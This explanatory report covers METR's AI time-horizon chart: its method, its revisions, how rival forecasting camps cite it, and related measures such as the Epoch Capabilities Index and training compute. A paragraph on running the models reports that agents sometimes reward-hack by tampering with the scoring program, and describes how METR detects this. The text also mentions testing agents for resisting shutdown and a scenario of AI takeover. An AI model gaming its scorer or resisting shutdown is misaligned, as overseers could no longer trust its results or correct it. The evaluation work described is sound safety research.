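# AI task-horizon trends and other measurements that opposing camps in the AI risk debate accept

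## Who disagrees, and why they all cite one chart

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of finishing a task that would take a human expert two hours, however long the system itself runs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, publishes a chart of time horizons for successive leading models.

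The chart plots each model's time horizon against its release date. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from eight hours to sixteen, and steady doubling appears as a straight line. The points lie close to such a line. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

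The revised estimates in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) give the first version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a 50% horizon of three and a half minutes. They put Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at five hours and twenty minutes, about ninety times as long. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report in The Information that, a year later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

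People who expect AI to surpass humans in nearly every field within a few years cite this chart, and so do people who expect decades of gradual change. Both groups accept largely the same data but draw incompatible conclusions about the future.

### The camps

Fast-automation forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research and engineering (AI R&D automation) within years. Progress would then speed up sharply, because each generation of systems would help build the next. The best-known statement of this view is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group.

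The normal-technology camp consists of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and others who think AI will spread as electricity did. Electricity changed nearly everything, but factories took decades to reorganise around it. The camp argues that the pace of change depends less on what a model can do in a test than on how fast firms, professions and laws can adapt.

Measurement critics hold that the chart is too flawed to support either kind of conclusion. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no good vertical axis because there is no scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. This argument counts equally against the claim that AI is improving exponentially and the claim that it has hit a wall.

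The camps disagree about the speed of change and about evidence, but people in the same camp can be hopeful or afraid. *AI 2027* forecasts rapid automation in both of its endings, one in which AI systems exterminate humanity and one in which people keep control of them and grow rich. Someone who expects slow change can look forward to a century of rising living standards or dread what employers and governments will do with the tools in the meantime. Two people who agree on speed and evidence may still want opposite policies.

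### METR

Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022 as ARC Evals, part of an AI safety organisation called the Alignment Research Center, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. In 2023 the group took its present name, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, and became a separate nonprofit. In an early reshuffle, Barnes became head of research and a colleague became executive director; Barnes is now chief executive. METR tests whether AI agents (systems that use tools and take a series of steps towards a goal) can do research, write applications, carry out cyberattacks or resist being shut down.

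The time-horizon chart is therefore a by-product of research into the dangers of AI. In a progress report that November, METR (2025) said its purpose was to find better predictors of capabilities that could lead to loss of control, and it planned for companies to use the results to manage risk and governments to use them to track it. METR works closely with the companies whose models it measures. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments, and these companies have given it access to models and free use of them.

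That closeness has drawn criticism. In September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive first promised to give METR greater access to the company, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not one, because it had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre which houses some of them. Anthropic began to give a METR team "employee-like access" in October, with METR free to publish the results of its risk assessments, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

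The objection applies more to METR's work as an auditor than to its chart. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, and outsiders have recalculated the results. They cannot repeat everything, because some of the tasks are private, but they can check whether the trend line follows from the scores. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, did so for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using different statistical assumptions.

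### Who cites the chart, and for what

Forecasters who expect fast automation project from the chart. Transformer's essay *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project's description of it as "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, usually scored out of a hundred, and it is hard to tell from a perfect score what a system could do next. The chart instead measures tasks in hours of human work, which have no upper limit, so a forecaster can extend the line past the last point and name a date when it reaches a month or a year.

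The same essay quotes Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who in 2025 called METR's benchmark many people's "first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal." Wang's phrase leaves open whether that would be good or bad, as does much of the sharing of the chart. Researchers, engineers and businesspeople post screenshots of it, usually to imply, according to the AI publication Transformer, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Transformer admits that it regularly cites the graph too. When METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with a horizon far above its predecessor's, the news reached general audiences within days. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described months of "excitement and unease" over a single graph.

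People worried about AI have also used the chart to argue for a slower forecast. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had taken seriously some arguments that 2025 would bring very fast progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reasoned that if those arguments were right, the best models might have reached a 50% horizon of eight hours by August of that year, but none had. The best models' horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about every 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Greenblatt took this as progress somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no sudden leap.

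The normal-technology authors focus on what the measured tasks leave out. In November 2026 METR published an update that added longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. One test asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. The other side can also cite these results, because the newest models' designs were rated "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

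Ramez Naam, a technology writer, cites the chart to attack the projections others base on it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) treats METR's horizons as a measure of benchmark performance and does not dispute that AI's abilities are impressive. Naam objects that the projections credit AI with far longer tasks than it completes in daily work at OpenAI and Google, according to those companies' own figures. OpenAI also uses METR's tasks for comparison, and reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on real assignments from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set.

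Policymakers encounter the chart through the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research that an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio prepares for governments. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a policy-oriented explainer, foxphilip calls the chart a key reference for that report. This suggests that people who brief governments take the chart seriously, but it doesn't show how much any government relies on it. METR also belongs to an AI safety consortium run by NIST, the US standards agency, works with the UK's AI Security Institute, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. These ties show that officials want METR's expertise, but not that they accept its trend line.

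The chart appeals to such different readers partly because of its unit. Kwa and colleagues proposed the time horizon because the practical meaning of benchmark scores was unclear, and an economist, a minister or an engineer who has never seen the tests can understand an hour of skilled work. METR's series also goes back to 2019, whereas most AI tests last a year or two before models solve nearly every problem in them. A reader who thinks a recent jump was a fluke can therefore compare it with earlier ones.

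### Record, reading and extrapolation

People who argue about the chart may disagree about the data, what the data measure, or where the trend goes next. METR measured which tasks each model completed and how long those tasks take people. Those data could be interpreted as measuring skill at self-contained programming tasks, for example, or the ability to do a professional's job. A person can accept the data and reject a particular interpretation, or accept both and still refuse to extend the trend line.

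The record relies partly on estimates. METR's January 2026 revision had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test for the possible bias that METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could also change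 the doubling time.

METR interprets its chart far more narrowly than many of the people who share it. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and results that a program can check. The human completion times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. METR therefore states that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day of an experienced professional's work, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

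Reading the straight line as steady progress assumes that equal steps on the vertical axis are equal advances in ability. Fithian found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, but that beyond thirty minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and take up the same height on the chart.

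Extrapolating the trend requires further choices, starting with which past period to use. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over a year, the slowest rate would multiply the horizon by between three and four, and the fastest by about seventeen. A forty-hour horizon would then grow to less than a month of work at the slowest rate and about four months at the fastest.

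*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, raised that to 24 in case the faster recent rate was the true one, and gave a 20% chance that the figure would exceed 40. By early March METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (margin of error 5.3 to 66), and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. In November, using a set with longer tasks, METR measured GPT-6 Astra's horizon at a working week, about the 40 hours that Cotra had given as the upper end of the likely range.

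## How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, because that time roughly tracks the number of steps in the task. AI agents often know enough to do each step of a job but fail when it needs many steps in a row, as Kwa and colleagues explain in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They credit Richard Ngo with the idea of describing an AI system by the length of human work it can match, which he proposed in 2023.

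### Choosing the tasks

METR published its first set of tasks, Time Horizon 1 (TH1), in March 2025. It had 170 tasks from three collections. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that METR had already tried out on people, and ranged from one minute of human work to 30 hours. Another seven were machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, each with an eight-hour limit. METR wrote the other 66, called software atomic actions (SWAA), for TH1. These are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. METR needed tasks this short to measure models from before 2023. GPT-2, the oldest model on the chart, has a horizon of two seconds.

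In one three-second task, the agent must pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script, a small program of typed commands. A one-minute task is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. In a nine-minute task, the agent must find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it must work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does so. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster by writing code for graphics chips. Kwa and colleagues think tasks start to resemble small paid projects at about an hour.

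Every task must be self-contained, so that a person and an AI agent start with the same information. A program must also be able to score the result. Software suits both requirements, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* adds that an agent writing software can check its own work as it goes. Much paid work meets neither requirement, which limits how far the results apply to it.

The parts of a task must also depend on one another. METR would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one and finish in an hour. Its typical task of several hours is more like repairing a complicated system in which each fix exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier fixes can understand.

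METR groups tasks that are variations on one another into families. To keep large families from dominating the result, it divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of nine tasks therefore counts three times as much as a standalone task, instead of nine times.

### Timing people

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. They average about five years' experience, and most went to one of the world's top hundred universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. For TH1, they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

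A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. With two people, that is the square root of their times multiplied together; with three, it is the cube root, and so on. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean treats someone who takes twice the typical time and someone who takes half of it as equally far from typical. It therefore fits a chart on which every doubling has the same height, and one very slow worker distorts it less than they would the ordinary average.

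METR leaves people's failed attempts out of the average. This hardly matters on the SWAA tasks, where people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, but on the longer HCAST and RE-Bench tasks they succeeded in only 286 of 558. If the people who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded, leaving them out makes a hard task look shorter than it is. When ErnestScribbler recalculated the results to account for the failures, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

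People get eight hours for each RE-Bench task, so METR treats every task as eight hours long. An agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

For some tasks METR has no reliable human time, so it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took when checking that the task worked. In TH1, researchers had estimated the length of 21 tasks. The estimated tasks are mostly long, and critics of the chart have emphasized them.

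### Running the models

A language model on its own only produces text. To make it an agent, METR connects it to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, passes it the results of each action and prompts it for the next. Staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose the scaffold that suits it and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run it on the main set of tasks.

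METR now runs each model six independent times on every task, down from about eight in the original study. A run ends when the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it may process. METR records each run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the agent must reach a threshold that represents human performance to succeed. For HCAST tasks, this is the same target that the human workers had to reach.

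An agent can sometimes get a passing score without doing the work, for instance by tampering with the program that scores it. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it by using language models, searching for keywords and reading the records. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores. METR also checks whether the model ran out of its text allowance, because cutting a model off too early would make it look weaker than it is.

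METR reports that the runs should take about a day, but breakdowns and reviews usually stretch the whole process to at least one or two weeks. METR does not measure every important model, and it publishes nothing about a model before its release. After the May 2026 update, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. A model may therefore be missing from the chart only because METR has not had time to measure it.

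Kwa and colleagues also compared 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 with 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length. GPT-4 failed 12 times because it kept repeating an action that did not work, while o1 failed that way only twice. o1 gave up too early more often, in 16 runs compared with GPT-4's 8, though its failures came on harder tasks. An agent that can notice a mistake and try something else will complete longer tasks even if it knows no more than before.

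### From scores to a horizon

METR now has, for each model, a list of tasks with a human time and a success rate for each. It summarises the list with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task and ln is the natural logarithm. A computer finds the values of h and β that best fit the model's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

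An invented example shows how both horizons come out of one curve. It is easier to follow in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because the formula then becomes a straight line:

ln(odds) = β ln h − β ln t

Suppose the fit for some model, with time in minutes, gives

ln(odds) = 3.83 − 0.8 ln t

The model's 50% horizon is the task length at which its odds of success are one to one. The logarithm of one is zero, so ln t = 3.83 / 0.8 = 4.79, and t is 120 minutes. Its 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds are four to one. The logarithm of four is 1.386, so ln t = (3.83 − 1.386) / 0.8 = 3.05, and t is about 21 minutes.

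The same curve gives this model a 75% chance on a half-hour task, a 25% chance on an eight-hour task and an 8% chance on a forty-hour one. The horizon is one point on a gradually falling curve, so a model with a two-hour horizon will fail some short tasks and finish some very long ones.

If β were 1.6 instead of 0.8 and the 50% horizon stayed at two hours, the 80% horizon would be 50 minutes. Two models can therefore have the same 50% horizon but differ considerably in how reliable they are. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, was typical. METR's first measurements of it, relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

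METR finds that a 50% success rate at a given task length combines tasks the model always solves, tasks it never solves, and tasks it solves only some of the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again helps only with that last group.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon, although an employer might care about it more than the other two. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and almost none could be faulty. If mistakes in the instructions or scoring made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would succeed only 98% of the time, so it would not reach 99% at any task length.

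The theory of how these models work doesn't require a logistic curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a public collection of mathematical programming problems and called the curve "a convenient functional form". It also tried an alternative in which the chance of success decays exponentially with human time, as if every extra minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake. The two methods ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of roughly the same size. But they differ on reliability, because under exponential decay the 80% horizon is always a little under a third of the 50% horizon, a smaller gap than METR finds.

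Kwa and colleagues report that the logistic curve fits METR's data fairly well, apart from a jump in success rates between the SWAA tasks of under a minute and the HCAST tasks of over a minute. The curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed this assumption, and the resulting horizons predicted successes and failures better.

### Error margins and the trend line

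Each horizon comes with a 95% interval, which METR calculates by resampling. It draws task families at random from the real set, some more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the runs at each task, then fits the curve again. METR repeats this 10,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. This range shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks happened to be in the set. The interval does not include the uncertainty in the human times, and when ErnestScribbler added that, the intervals widened by 14%.

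METR fits a straight line to the points on the chart for models that were at the frontier when they came out. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. Using 12 frontier models from GPT-2 to o3, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240. For 80% horizons, the whole line was lower but its slope was nearly the same, giving a doubling time of 204 days.

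The doubling time is more certain than any single model's horizon, because all the models are tested on the same tasks. If the tasks labelled "one hour" happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the doubling time stays the same as long as every horizon is too long by the same factor. An error that differs between old and new models would change the doubling time.

METR also tried fitting a constant yearly increase and a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, to the data up to March 2025. Both fitted much worse than steady doubling. METR rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowdown. It adds that fitting such a curve to only its early, rising part could give almost any ceiling, because small changes in the data would move the ceiling a long way.

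### How a new set of tasks changed the trend

In January 2026 METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1. The update added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total to 228. Most of the removed and revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on just five of the 31, compared with six of the 14.

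METR re-measured 14 models. The table gives the 50% horizons for seven of them in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last row adds the figures Cotra reports for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out later.

| Model | Released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
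| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 720 (318–3,960) |

Nearly every new estimate lies within the old interval for the same model, but the older models' estimates fell and the recent models' rose. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, released 32 months later, the horizon grew about 54-fold on the old tasks and 91-fold on the new ones. That is 5.7 doublings on the old tasks and 6.5 on the new, so the doubling time calculated from these two models alone drops from 5.6 months to 4.9, although neither model had changed.

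The full calculation gives the same result. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on TH1 (interval 129 to 211) and 131 days on TH1.1 (107 to 161). At the first rate, the horizon becomes between four and five times as long in a year, and at the second, about seven times as long. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR could not run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and reused their old scores, so this comparison is a weaker test of the new tasks.

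METR had also switched the software that runs the tests from its own system to one developed by the UK's AI Security Institute. To measure the effect of the switch, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. The estimate for o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the changes and that most came from the tasks and from chance. It said the new tasks probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty because it had no strict rule for which tasks to include. METR thinks the new set is better, but the measured trend depends on the tasks used, and the revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth.

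Kwa and colleagues had already found a larger effect of this kind. They applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software projects, using engineers' estimates of how long each fix would take. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from the same period on METR's own tasks. When METR's contractors tried the easiest fixes, they took much longer than the engineers had estimated. The low estimates had therefore made the weaker models' horizons too short, which made later growth look faster than it was.

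Because of these revisions, it matters which version a figure comes from. In early January 2026, AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gave Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes. By the end of the month, the figure for the same model was 5 hours 20 minutes.

### When the tasks became too easy

A test is saturated when models solve nearly everything in it. A scale measured in hours of work has no maximum, but any set of tasks can still become saturated because it has a longest task. Most of the tasks behind the original chart took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

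To find the task length at which a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that length. Claude Opus 4.6 solved so many of the tasks that its result depended on a handful of long ones. When a resample leaves out most of the failures, the fitted curve hardly falls and the estimated horizon becomes much longer. This makes the interval lopsided. Its lower end, 5.3 hours, is a bit less than half the central estimate of 12 hours, while its upper end, 66 hours, is five and a half times the central estimate and more than double the longest task in TH1.

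Small choices in fitting the curve also start to matter. METR's first figure for Claude Opus 4.6, in February, was 14 hours 30 minutes. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in regularisation, a setting that keeps the fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Two days later Cotra gave the horizon as about 12 hours, but did not take the number literally and wrote that the task set could barely distinguish between such strong models.

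In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. METR also leaves models above that limit out of its trend line, so for a time the strongest models did not affect the measured rate of progress. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, follows the same rule in its own calculations.

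Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced the longer tasks on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* The new set, TH2, concentrates on abilities that bear on AI R&D automation. According to Newsroom America, it adds open-ended tasks that call for judgment and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set. On the checkable tasks, the best models' horizon has continued to double steadily, about every 3.6 months according to Faisal, and is now about the working week measured for GPT-6 Astra.

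TH2 can measure longer time horizons, but its results are less certain because most of its human times are estimates. Timing people on long tasks is expensive. Three successful attempts at a forty-hour task take 120 hours of skilled work, and many attempts at tasks this long fail.

Press reports compared the new doubling time of 3.6 months with a doubling every four months on "the original" chart, but the original paper reported seven months. Four months is roughly the TH1.1 figure for models since 2023. Compared with seven months, 3.6 months looks nearly twice as fast. It is about 110 days, which is faster than TH1.1's 131 days since 2023 and slower than its 89 days since 2024. These figures come from different tasks and periods, so comparing them does not show whether progress is speeding up.

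### What a horizon does not mean

METR explains on its results page that the horizon measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need, not by how long an AI agent can work unattended. An agent that succeeds at a two-hour task usually finishes several times faster than a person would. It often writes in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error, and it has less to look up. METR does not publish exact running times because they vary greatly depending on which company hosts the model. If a company reports that its agent worked alone for 30 hours, readers cannot tell from that whether a skilled person would have needed 30 hours or three.

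A time horizon also doesn't cover all intellectual work. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons differ greatly in length, so a model with a horizon of several hours in software may have a horizon of only minutes in another field.

A third mistake is to overlook that the hours are a newcomer's and include time spent learning how the project works. METR tested how much this matters with a small number of real repairs to its own software. Outside contractors took between five and 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The AI agents' success rates matched the rates predicted from their horizons when METR used the contractors' times as the task lengths, but fell short when it used the maintainers' times. At those ratios, a two-hour horizon corresponds to between seven and 24 minutes of work by someone who knows the project well.

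## Other measurements that opposing camps use

METR's chart comes from one organisation's tests, mostly of software work. Readers can check it against an index that combines dozens of tests, the computing power that goes into models, or how much customers spend on them. These have all risen quickly, but they measure different things, and people can accept all of them without accepting the conclusions another camp draws from them.

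### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most single tests saturate too soon to show a long trend. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to genetics. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the exam appeared in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, which is about as high as they can legitimately score because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Researchers have written harder exams, but nobody knows how to convert scores on those exams into MMLU scores.

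Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get round this problem. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the approach to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. If one model has taken tests A and B, and another has taken B and C, their scores on B show how the two models compare, which helps to show how hard A is relative to C. With enough overlaps, every model and test can go on one scale, even if no model has taken all the tests.

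Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α sets how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and found the values of C, D and α that came closest to reproducing all the scores at once.

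On their original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, GPT-4 should score 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or 23%, and GPT-5 should score 1 / (1 + e^−1.95), or 88%. The curve has the same S shape as METR's, but METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch AI infers a test's difficulty from how models do on it and uses no human performance data in the index.

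Epoch AI now sets the scale by arbitrarily fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem in writing before answering) came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. A line rising 14 points a year from GPT-5 would have reached about 168 by November, so Claude Fable 5.2 is well above it. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI may now be speeding up AI research, but add that this score is a single data point.

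The index agrees closely with METR's chart. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores account for 85% of the variation in METR's horizons, measured on a logarithmic scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles about every 130 days, almost exactly METR's TH1.1 figure of 131 days for models since 2023. The figures match partly because the five-point conversion comes from comparing the index with METR's horizons. The agreement still shows that METR's trend is not limited to METR's own tasks.

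Ho and colleagues also tested whether the index would reveal the sudden acceleration that *AI 2027* describes. In simulated data, their method usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but it also gave false alarms in 38% of the simulations that had no acceleration. On the real data, it showed progress speeding up by a factor of 1.95 in about April 2024, a little below their twofold threshold. They recommend using the method to flag a possible acceleration for further investigation, which seems about right given the false alarms.

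Both AI companies and outside forecasters use the index. Google DeepMind paid for the work by Ho and colleagues, and two of the five authors work there. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic built its own version, with internal tests added, for its safety evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. The index can also support the argument that scores overstate how useful models are. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the index's two top-scoring models fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

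A single number hides differences between models. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. The index also inherits the faults of the tests in it. Developers can train their models to do well on popular tests, and Epoch AI thinks some developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make their models look closer to the leaders than they are. The claim that ten points mean the same amount of progress at 100 as at 140 depends on the S-shaped curve being the right one. Measurement critics who object to the vertical axis of METR's chart have at least as much reason to object to this one, because ECI points, unlike hours of work, aren't a unit people know.

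### Training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) takes its headline finding from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on AI. Doubling every five months is roughly a fivefold increase each year.

Several other measures are also called "compute", and they grow at different rates. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You counts only the chips sold each quarter, whose combined computing power has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Josh You also reports, in *Anthropic's compute spending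 is increasing by 4x per year*, that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The first two rates can't both last. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the stock of chips only 3.3-fold, the share of the world's chips needed to train a leading model will rise by about 60% a year, or about tenfold over five years, unless training runs get longer. The Stanford figure covers an earlier period than the latest chip data, so training compute may already be growing more slowly.

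How much a slowdown would matter depends on how much compute improves capability. Ho and colleagues estimated this from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each generation, Meta trained models of different sizes with the same methods and data, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. On average, ten times the compute raised a model's capability by about 0.39 on their original scale, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

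They then measured how much the leading models had improved beyond what their extra compute would explain, and attributed that improvement to better methods. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability had fallen about sixfold a year. Leading models gained about 0.55 a year on the scale, and better methods alone would have given them about 0.3. But the sixfold figure is very uncertain. Estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold, mainly because the measured benefit of extra compute differed between LLaMA generations.

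People who disagree about the future can accept the same compute figures and still disagree about how much progress comes from compute and how much from better methods. Those who credit mostly compute should expect a slowdown when chips, electricity or money run short, while those who credit better methods can expect progress to continue, and perhaps to speed up once AI systems help find those methods. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no additional chips or researchers, using METR's horizons to estimate how fast AI takes over research tasks. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. That share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of those gains differ by a factor of ten.

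### MirrorCode

MirrorCode tests whether an AI agent can rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. Epoch AI developed it with METR, which also gave a grant for the work. The agent can run the original program on any input and see the output. It also gets the documentation and some example tests, but no internet access. It must then write a program whose output exactly matches the original's on hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI explains that about a third of the tests stay hidden until the end so that an agent can't pass by storing the right answers.

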